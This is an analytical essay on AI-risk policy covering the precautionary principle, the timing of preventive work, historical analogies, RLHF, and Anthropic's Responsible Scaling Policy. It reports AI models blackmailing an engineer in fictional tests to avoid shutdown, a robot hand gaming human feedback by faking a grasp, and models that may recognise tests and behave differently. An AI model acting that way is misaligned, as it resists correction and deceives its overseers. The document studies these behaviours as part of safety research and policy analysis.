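Governments agreed on the best-known version of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under it, where damage might be serious or irreversible, governments may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle does not specify how probable the damage must be. The phrase "cost-effective" also allows governments to weigh costs, so a government that used the threshold formula would be following Principle 15.

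Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that together with the human right to life it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Their argument begins from general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", which is a weak foundation, since the same is true of many inventions. They also cite somewhat stronger evidence from a 2022 survey, in which more than a third of participating researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

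The philosopher Hans Jonas asked for more caution than the Rio Declaration requires. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he advised giving more weight to the worse forecast when the stakes are very high. He reasoned that nature makes small changes and can survive many mistakes, while modern technology makes large changes quickly. He also thought that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, even for a great benefit. Someone using a threshold of 2% would act on the tournament experts' 3% but not on the superforecasters' 0.4%. Jonas would advise them to give more weight to the experts' forecast and act.

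The rule is sensible when two forecasts are about equally well supported. Without that condition, policymakers would have to act on the most alarming forecast, however weak its evidence, and anyone who wants a ban would have a reason to exaggerate.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions carry risks too, so a rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both action and inaction. If a government delays a model that could help criminals attack hospitals, it may also delay the tool that would have found the flaws in the hospitals' software. People who invoke the precautionary principle often miss this because they consider only one of the dangers. Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to the threshold formula, because officials can include the side effects of a precaution in *C*. He himself accepted a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes.

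Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, set out conditions for such a principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He drew on John Rawls's account of when it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the other outcomes may be. There are four conditions:

1. **Nobody has reliable probabilities.** If people do have them, they should use them.
2. **People care little about what they would gain by taking the risk.** The cautious option already gives them most of what they want.
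3. **The risky options could lead to outcomes that people cannot accept.** A merely disappointing result is not enough.
4. **The threats are realistic.** This excludes the mugger and other stories with nothing behind them.

These conditions support some precautions against advanced AI much better than others. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that might help people make biological weapons, and a three-month delay would allow more testing. The danger is realistic and unacceptable, and users would lose little by waiting. A permanent ban on advanced AI would be less likely to meet the second condition, because it could mean forgoing cures for serious diseases. The first condition is the most debatable, since some people consider the existing forecasts good enough to use and can therefore return to the threshold formula.

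### The review of 88 false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms and judged that only four really were. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing authorities on regulation. They were testing a claim critics often make, that widespread precaution would lead governments to regulate many minor or imaginary risks. One of the four false alarms was the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

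The European Environment Agency's series on early warnings had mostly covered warnings that governments ignored, so the agency wanted an analysis of false alarms too. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reported the results in the series in 2013, and the Nature Institute quotes its conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced". In the same volume, the agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes resistance to the precautionary principle partly to businesses that would bear its short-term costs, and partly to scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

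The count of false alarms depends on how one classifies unresolved cases. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to measure how often precaution goes wrong, but objected that Hansen et al. used "questionable criteria" to classify many highly uncertain risks as real. When nobody yet knows whether a danger exists, the warning could still prove right or wrong, so four is closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

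A larger problem is that Hansen and colleagues began with accusations of false alarm rather than a sample of precautions, so their figure of four out of 88 is weak evidence of how often precautions turn out to be needless. Companies complain most about rules that cost them money, including good ones, which would fill the list with unfounded accusations. A needless rule can also easily stay off the list, because the absence of harm makes it look successful. The review does give officials good reason to check before believing that a famous scare was baseless.

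A better design starts with a set of warnings and checks which ones proved true. Mazur did this with 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects such as DDT, fluoridation and birth control pills, using decades of hindsight. He then looked for early signs that could have helped people tell the true warnings from the false ones, including who first raised the alarm and what biases its main supporters had. Nobody can do the same for advanced AI yet, because most of the warnings are too recent.

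Even an accurate false-alarm rate would not be enough to tell whether governments were too cautious. If the threshold for acting is a 2% chance that a danger is real, governments are right to act on a danger with a 5% chance, even though 19 out of 20 such precautions will prove unnecessary. If nearly every past precaution had proved necessary, that would suggest governments had been waiting too long.

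### Measures that produce evidence and measures that restrict

The two sides of the argument about evidence disagree less in practice than they seem to. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because these can supply the missing evidence.

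They list fifteen such measures, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine. Britain, Canada and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety or security, though some American states have since passed disclosure laws.

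A legal duty to document risks may be necessary because companies can have good reason not to write their worries down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that an engineer who reports a possible design flaw by email may create evidence for the other side in a lawsuit. If every developer has to document its risks, a company gains less by keeping quiet, and courts can compare its precautions with those of its competitors.

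Some developers object that the paperwork is a burden and that reporting now will lead to restrictions later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the reports do persuade lawmakers to go further, that is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This is a good reply to the second objection, but they are too optimistic about the burden when they call the downside of registration "practically negligible". That may be true of a short form, but an independent assessment can take months, and a company that has to finish one before release is restricted in the meantime.

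| Measure | What officials can learn | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which tests and safeguards a company uses | Staff time and the risk of leaks | The company leaves out unfavourable facts. |
| Incident reports | Which harms have begun | Staff time | Reports come too late for irreversible harm. |
| Testing before release | What a model can do | Delay and scarce experts | The model recognises the test and behaves differently. |
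| Limits on release | Little, unless there is also a trial | Lost benefits | Officials restrict the wrong thing. |

Incident reports work worst for models that people can download, because the developer can't see how anyone uses them, as the United Nations panel notes. Outsiders also have difficulty observing how a developer uses models internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report regularly to a regulator on these internally used models. Each report would include a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptably low. If a change seriously undermined that argument, the developer would have 14 days to send a new report. Otherwise it would report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one.

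Officials can also use the threshold formula to work out how much a test is worth. Suppose the chance of harm is 1%, with *C* = 1 and *L* = 50. Restricting the system immediately would avoid an expected loss of 0.5 at an expected cost of 0.99, so it isn't worthwhile. Now suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. Restricting only the systems it flags would avoid an expected loss of 0.40 at an expected cost of about 0.05. The test is worth the difference, about 0.35, so officials should require it if it costs less than about a third as much as a needless restriction.

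If models learn to recognise the test and it therefore flags only 10% of the dangerous ones, it is almost worthless. Even the more accurate version is useful only if officials will act on the result. A flagged system has about a 14% chance of being dangerous, which is seven times the threshold but far from proof. Officials who insist on 95% certainty would release the system anyway, so for them the test would be a waste of money.

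## Choosing preventive work that can succeed in time

People may have good evidence that a harm is coming and still be unable to do anything about it. A problem's tractability is how much a given amount of work would reduce it, and many critics of early AI safety work think that such work would reduce future harms hardly at all. Some point out that nobody can study dangerous systems that don't exist yet. Others think that one company's caution changes nothing while its rivals carry on. Critics also complain that attention to future harms comes at the expense of people whom AI is harming now.

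### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, told a conference in March 2016 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He admitted that intelligent robots might be possible some day, as Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng said that nearly all of AI's economic value at the time came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, and that such examples were scarce. He saw no realistic path from there to a threat to humanity. A year later he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years.

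Ng's forecast now looks wrong. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, so the shortage of labelled data he described no longer matters much, and the strongest systems can now do work that would take a programmer a day. He also wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough and that nobody could predict when it would come, which should have made him less confident that it was centuries away.

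The comparison with overpopulation on Mars is also weak because overpopulation builds up over generations, so settlers could track it and respond. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI research was more like a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Engineers would have to solve that problem before the first landing.

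Still, Ng was partly right. Someone designing an air supply for Mars knows what lungs need and what the Martian atmosphere contains. In 2016 nobody knew how a dangerous AI system would work, so a researcher could easily have spent years on a safeguard for the wrong kind of machine.

### Ord on the timing of work

The philosopher Toby Ord calls this problem nearsightedness in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014). A person might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another danger was greater, that a different part of AI mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers will also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done closer to when the danger would arise.

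Other work is more valuable when it starts early. Discovering that a field is heading in the wrong direction helps more in its second year than in its twentieth. Training at the start of a career is useful for longer. Savings earn interest, and a person who joins a field can recruit others. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. He thought that setting direction and building resources early might be ten times as valuable as doing so later.

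These tenfold figures are informal guesses, and they depend on how much time is left. Ord took his dates from a survey in which the typical expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the typical prominent researcher gave the same chance by 2050. He therefore assumed most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Many experts now expect such systems within ten years. The table shows how many hours of later work an hour of work today is worth, if money earns 3% a year after inflation and a field grows by 20% a year.

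| Years until the danger | Hours bought by saving money | Hours bought by building the field |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.4 | 237 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The figure of 237 is too high, because no field keeps growing by 20% a year for thirty years. It runs out of people who are easy to interest. But the drop in the other rows is real, and someone who expects the danger in five years has much less reason to spend that time recruiting. Nearsightedness also matters less when the danger is that close, since the dangerous systems will probably resemble those that researchers can already examine.

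Ord later added an argument for early research that he got from Owen Cotton-Barratt. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt argues that people may be neglecting the possibility that AI comes soon. This may be unlikely, but if it happens, nobody will have time to deal with it later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger arrives in five years, when the field will have done 500 researcher-years of work, and a 90% chance that it arrives in 25 years, after 20,000. If the value of an extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the work done by then, it is worth 40 times as much in the early case. More than four-fifths of its expected value then comes from the 10% chance. This assumes that the same work would be equally useful in either case. Nearsightedness makes that doubtful, but the 40-fold difference leaves a good deal of room for error.

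In a more recent essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to know when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a mixture of work that allows for this uncertainty. A funder can spread money across work suited to several possible dates, even if each researcher has to pick one.

### When the warning comes too late

Some work takes too long to wait for better information. Suppose a safeguard takes four years to build, and clear warning comes two years before the danger. If people wait for the warning to start, the safeguard will be two years late. Doubling the staff may not help, because some stages can't begin until others have finished. Ord compares this to building a skyscraper, where builders need one storey in place before they can start the next.

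It doesn't follow that they should build the whole safeguard now, because the danger may never arrive. Suppose the chance that it does is 20%, and that it is at least four years away. Designing the safeguard takes two years and costs 10, and constructing it takes another two and costs 90. Each year of exposure does damage of 500. The expected costs, including damage, are:

| Plan | With two years' warning | With one year's warning |
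|---|---|---|
| Wait for the warning, then design and build | 220 | 320 |
| Design and build now | 100 | 100 |
| Design now, build after the warning | 28 | 128 |

With two years' warning and a 20% chance of danger, people who wait have an expected cost of 220, because if the danger comes they pay 100 for the safeguard and suffer damage of 1,000. People who finish the design early pay 10 for certain and another 90 if the danger comes, for an expected cost of 28. Designing early is better than waiting whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%. If the warning comes only one year ahead, however, the early designers face a year of exposure, and building the whole safeguard in advance is cheaper. The reliability of the warning therefore matters a great deal, and better monitoring may be worth paying for just to get a longer warning.

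Lead times vary widely. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders it was paying to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal for its chemical and biological filters on 6 October, almost three months early. The work had started before February, since the company already had a technical approach in mind, but the result still suggests that some safeguards take months. Laws take longer, as the European Union's experience shows. Its expert group recommended in June 2019 that binding rules be considered, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties due to begin later.

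### Szilard and fission

Research and hospital backups can help even if no rival cooperates, so the claim that one developer's caution changes nothing applies mainly to restraint. Restraint may also help, even if it only delays a release. If one developer holds back a model and another company releases a similar one six months later, hospitals have had six months to repair their software, though the delay achieves nothing if they don't use it.

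The research group AI Impacts looked for past efforts that resembled AI safety work. Its *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists six features of such efforts: the danger is unlike earlier ones, leading scientists are mostly unconcerned, the prediction is complicated, the remedy has few other uses, people get little feedback on whether it is working, and they begin at least fifteen years ahead. Critics had suggested that few successful efforts had these features, which might mean that such efforts usually fail, or only that people rarely try them.

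The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard's work is one of the closest matches. By 1934, four years before anyone discovered nuclear fission, he had patented a nuclear chain reaction and described how it could explode. The British War Office refused his request to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty accepted in 1936, after he explained that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Few other scientists took much interest for at least five years.

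After German chemists discovered fission at the end of 1938, Szilard and a few colleagues began asking other physicists to withhold sensitive results. They persuaded many scientists and journal editors, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on how many neutrons fission releases. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions that Joliot-Curie's paper led several governments to start nuclear weapons programmes and largely ended the first secrecy effort. Szilard kept pressing for secrecy, and by May 1940 American physicists knew him as its leading advocate.

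Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The patent did not keep the idea secret or interest the military. She also finds that the letter he and Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a government committee, but apparently not to the later acceleration of the American programme.

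Szilard's foresight was remarkable, but it achieved less than the usual story suggests. His specific remedy of 1934 failed, while the secrecy campaign, which came after fission had made the danger concrete, probably had some effect. This pattern fits Ord's account fairly well. But Szilard could act quickly in 1939 partly because he had been thinking about chain reactions for years, so the early work was still useful.

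Secrecy was difficult for Szilard because it needed nearly everyone to agree. If each of ten laboratories independently has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is about 60%. With a hundred laboratories, it is 0.6%. Advanced AI has fewer than a hundred leading developers, but they have thousands of employees and sell access to what they build. Szilard was also trying to keep a weapon from a particular enemy, and he wanted the United States to pursue it first. Having the right country finish first would not remove the risk that an AI system escapes its own maker's control.

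### The Asilomar conference

Biologists had more success in agreeing to stop. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues were working on combining DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli* until colleagues persuaded him that the bacteria might escape the laboratory. In 1974 a committee he chaired asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments of this kind. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reports that many disagreed but complied.

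In February 1975, scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift the moratorium. Berg later observed that the scientists acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. One speaker warned that if they did nothing, the public would turn against them and politicians would step in. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, experts estimated the risk of each kind of experiment, matched the safety rules to it, and let the research continue.

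The dangers the scientists had feared turned out to be "effectively nonexistent", according to MIRI's *New report* on Asilomar (2015), another summary of Grace's research. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists could have known this at the time. Grace credits the conference with improving laboratory safety in general. It also plausibly averted regulation, which is a benefit only if the field was better off unregulated.

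Asilomar is therefore weak evidence that people can prevent a distant catastrophe. The danger the biologists had in mind was immediate, and there was probably no catastrophe to prevent. It is better evidence that competitors can stop for a while. But the biologists knew one another, lost little by pausing for some months, and got much of their funding from government grants. Nobody brings rival AI companies together to agree on a pause, and a company that stops for the same period may lose customers and investors.

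The biologists' remedy also fits AI imperfectly. John Marken, in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, notes that much of the thinking after Asilomar equated safety with keeping organisms inside the laboratory. That approach helps little with engineered crops, which are meant to grow outdoors. AI companies also build most of their models for use outside the laboratory.

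The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases somewhat like AI in which private actors restrained themselves. Such efforts seem more likely when the risk is obvious, the field is small, respected scientists support them, and the government looks ready to intervene if nobody else does. Gatekeepers such as journals also help. Respected scientists support such efforts in AI, and governments are increasingly attentive. But the field is no longer small, and developers don't need a journal's permission to release a model.

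### Learning from human feedback

The most influential product of early AI safety research is a method for teaching a system what people want when nobody can write it down as a formula. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. A simulated robot tried out movements, and a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that would predict these choices. If two clips score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

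e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

A clip that scores one point higher than another should win the comparison about 73% of the time. The robot then practised whatever raised its score. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

OpenAI applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used similar training. Safety researchers had developed the method to make AI follow human wishes, and it also made AI far easier to sell.

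Critics concluded that the research had mainly sped up AI development. ChatGPT's success drew in money and competitors, which left less time to solve the harder problems. They also doubted that the method made systems safe in the way that mattered, since it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. A more capable system might deceive its judges about more important things.

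Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had only a small effect on the speed of AI progress. In his view, companies could have made useful products by training models to imitate good answers, and someone would have tried RLHF soon anyway. He also thought researchers needed to get this simple method working before they could study its failures and develop better methods.

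The size of the acceleration is a guess, because nobody can rerun the last decade without the 2017 paper. The preference for a much smaller model suggests that the method had commercial value. Christiano's argument that others would soon have invented it is plausible, but it also applies to the benefits. If the method would have appeared a year later anyway, safety researchers deserve blame for about a year of the speed-up and credit for about a year of the better behaviour. People choosing safety research should ask beforehand whether a rival would want the safeguard more than the product improvement.

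### What safety research can do in 2026

Training on human feedback on conversations proved inadequate for AI agents. In fictional tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behavior in Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, and in none of them did the model use tools to carry out a task.

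Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious fix, training the model on thousands of situations like the test, with example answers in which it declined to misbehave. This cut the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. They then tried training on quite different conversations, in which a person faces a dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These did as well with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour.

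In another experiment, training on documents about the company's principles for Claude, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training directly on situations like the test had not improved behaviour on separate audits. Such direct training is risky because a company could lose its ability to detect the problem while most of it remained.

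These results support both sides of the argument about timing. People had warned for decades that a machine might resist being switched off, and they were right. But nobody in 2014 could have worked out that advice about other people's dilemmas would help, because that depends on how language models learn. The researchers needed a model that misbehaved, and they made considerable progress within about a year of having one.

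It is less clear how far such progress extends. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since one method can generalise better than another and still leave gaps. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought most current models were fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

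Lindsey's team long aimed to understand the inner workings of AI models completely, but now concentrates on work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith (2025) explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two leading teams scaling back their most ambitious long-term plans looks shortsighted, although the earlier research gave Lindsey's colleagues methods they now use to investigate why models have misbehaved.

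AI can now do some of the research itself. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described the plan for OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which was to train a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and have it work out how to align superintelligence by mid-2027. OpenAI later closed the team, but *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from an Anthropic programme, reported success on a narrower version of the task. AI agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten faults, including deception, social bias and revealing private information. The agents proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

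For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

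If research will soon be this cheap, there is a case for leaving much of it until later, but building better tests is among the safer choices for early research because it makes the cheap labour that comes later more useful. The agents succeeded because people had already built tests that showed whether a method worked, and agents that trained against a single test did not find methods that generalised. Nobody has such tests for the hardest questions, such as how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that on those questions AI systems doing the research could, without intending to deceive, produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that the next system is safe.

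### Competition for attention

Ng complained that fear of evil AI was leading policymakers "to misallocate resources to address a phantom" when they should have been dealing with lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* took a similar view, urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point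 scale. They did not consistently reduce worry about present harms, which every group considered more likely than a catastrophe.

The second experiment produced one contrary result. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

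This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make the public forget about bias. It bears much less on Ng's complaint, which was about resources. People can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but the hours a parliament spends on one bill and the money a foundation spends on one grant aren't available for another. Researchers would have to track budgets to find out whether money for future harms is taken from work on present ones. A new donor who funds work on future harms instead of malaria nets takes nothing from work on biased hiring software, but a regulator that moves ten inspectors from hiring software to future harms does.

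Some work also helps prevent both present and future harms. The ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied include biased answers, which harm people today, and power-seeking, which is mainly a concern about future systems. An agency short of staff can reasonably start with work that addresses both. The conflict remains for work that addresses only future harm, such as research on supervising systems far more intelligent than people, and there the agency has to decide how much effort preventing that harm deserves.

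### Resilience and the order of technologies

Preventive work can build resilience without changing AI. Backing up hospital records, for example, requires less foresight about how a future system will work. An essay from the Federation of American Scientists recommends building the capacity to make better decisions instead of trying to predict exactly what is coming.

People can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that a defence is ready before the danger it addresses. Bostrom called this differential technological development in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He doubted that people could permanently stop a useful technology, but thought they could speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones.

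The order in which a harmful technology and the defense against it arrive may matter more than the date of either. Suppose criminals will have an AI tool for breaking into hospitals' computer systems in three years, and hospitals will finish repairing their software in five. If each year of exposure brings a 4% chance of a disastrous attack, the chance over two years is about 7.8%. Finishing the repairs a year earlier or delaying the tool by a year would reduce the chance to 4%. A general pause that delays both by a year would leave it at 7.8%.

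Speeding up the repairs is usually easier, because it needs only the hospitals and a funder. Delaying the tool requires every capable developer to cooperate, which is the problem Szilard faced. A protective technology can also be hard to separate from a dangerous one, as was the case with human feedback. An AI system that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can also help a criminal find them, so defenders gain only if they get the system first and repair the flaws it finds.

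| Kind of work | What people must foresee | Needs rivals to cooperate? | How it can be wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on making models safe | Roughly how the models will work | No, but developers must adopt it | The design changes, or the research mostly improves the product. |
| Resilience | Which services people can't do without | No | The harm leaves nobody able to recover. |
| Speeding up a defence | What kind of attack to expect | No | Attackers use the same technology first. |
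| Slowing down a danger | Which technology is dangerous | Usually | One developer refuses. |

The right mix of preventive work depends on the harm and the time left. Criminals already use AI tools, so a health ministry spending money this year should put most of it into backups and repairs, which will be useful within months. If it is worried about more capable attackers in 2030, it can also pay for better ways to test models and for training security staff. A government concerned about dependence on a few AI companies has longer, perhaps ten or twenty years, but contracts and laws are slow to change, and early signs of trouble may be hard to notice. It would do well to draft rules for changing suppliers before anyone is sure they will be needed.

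## Setting conditions for release in advance

Developers can also write rules before they need them. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to apply specific safeguards if a system shows a specific capability. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the promise takes effect.

### Why decide early

It helps to decide what counts as dangerous before anyone's bonus depends on the answer. A month before a launch, a company has usually paid for the computing power, given its customers a date and seen a rival announce something similar. Its finance staff can calculate what each week of delay would cost, but the harm a delay might prevent is still an estimate. Under this pressure, test results that would have worried everyone two years earlier may start to look tolerable. Some of the pressure is legitimate, because users do lose something when a useful model comes late.

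Early promises are also easier to agree on. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a beginner make a biological weapon can still agree to require safeguards if it does. If the safeguards would cost $1 billion and the sceptic sees a 5% chance of needing them, the promise has an expected cost of only $50 million.

The drawback is that people make these promises when they know least. In 1908, for example, a careful government might have made an if-then commitment about dust. A company therefore needs a way to revise its promise, but it can use the same procedure to abandon the promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

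### The parts of an if-then commitment

Suppose a company is worried that criminals will use its next model to attack hospitals. A complete commitment would have five parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model can break into an ordinary hospital's network without expert help. |
| Test | Outside testers try the model on twenty copies of hospital networks. Getting into three or more counts as crossing the threshold. |
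| Safeguard | Filters stop at least 95% of the attacks that paid testers attempt through the company's product. |
| Who decides | The safety officer decides, and only the board can overrule her. |
| What happens on failure | The company does not release the model, and its own staff use it only for testing, until the filters work. |

The threshold describes a real-world danger, which the test only approximates. A model that gets into two of the twenty copies might still get into a real hospital with weaker defences.

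Models also improve between tests, so the tests have to trigger a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Under its first policy, Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. It aimed to set the warning threshold at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the threshold could then quadruple in effective compute before the next test and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

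Anthropic also tested every three months until October 2024, when it lengthened the interval to six months because its teams had been rushing. It dropped the sixfold margin at the same time because its staff could not make confident enough predictions to maintain it. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as recent estimates suggest, it grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. The change probably improved the tests but delayed any warnings.

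Companies most often leave out the commitment to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready. Without that commitment, a promise to build a safeguard means much less.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and eleven others have followed. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". If it couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would have to stop.

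Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined the second and third levels in detail but deliberately left the higher ones mostly undefined. It hoped to define them once it knew more, and expected that by then governments would see the dangers and help.

The promise had an exception, which in the first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the second version to let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have thought the promise was unconditional.

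The policy was first seriously tested in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. These include filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Like other developers that year, Anthropic acted without proof that its new model needed the safeguards.

Anthropic's experience is good evidence that if-then commitments can work. The company credits the policy with making staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launch, and says the burden was reasonable. But this was a fairly easy trial, because the safeguards were ready and the release went ahead. It doesn't show what the company would have done if the safeguards had been a year late.

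### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pause commitment. It gave three main reasons:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave an unclear answer, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
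- **Governments were slow.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **No company could build the later safeguards alone.** Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

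Ambiguity is a poor reason to drop a pause commitment, since a company can apply the safeguard whenever it is in doubt, as Anthropic did in 2025. The third reason is stronger, because if a safeguard is impossible, promising to wait for it means stopping indefinitely. A critic could answer that nobody should build a model that needs an impossible safeguard. Anthropic replies that others would build it anyway, with weaker protection, while careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and influence the industry. This resembles Tan's model of a race in which holding back achieves nothing because the rival deploys regardless. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

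Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason, which Williams and Freund summarise. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

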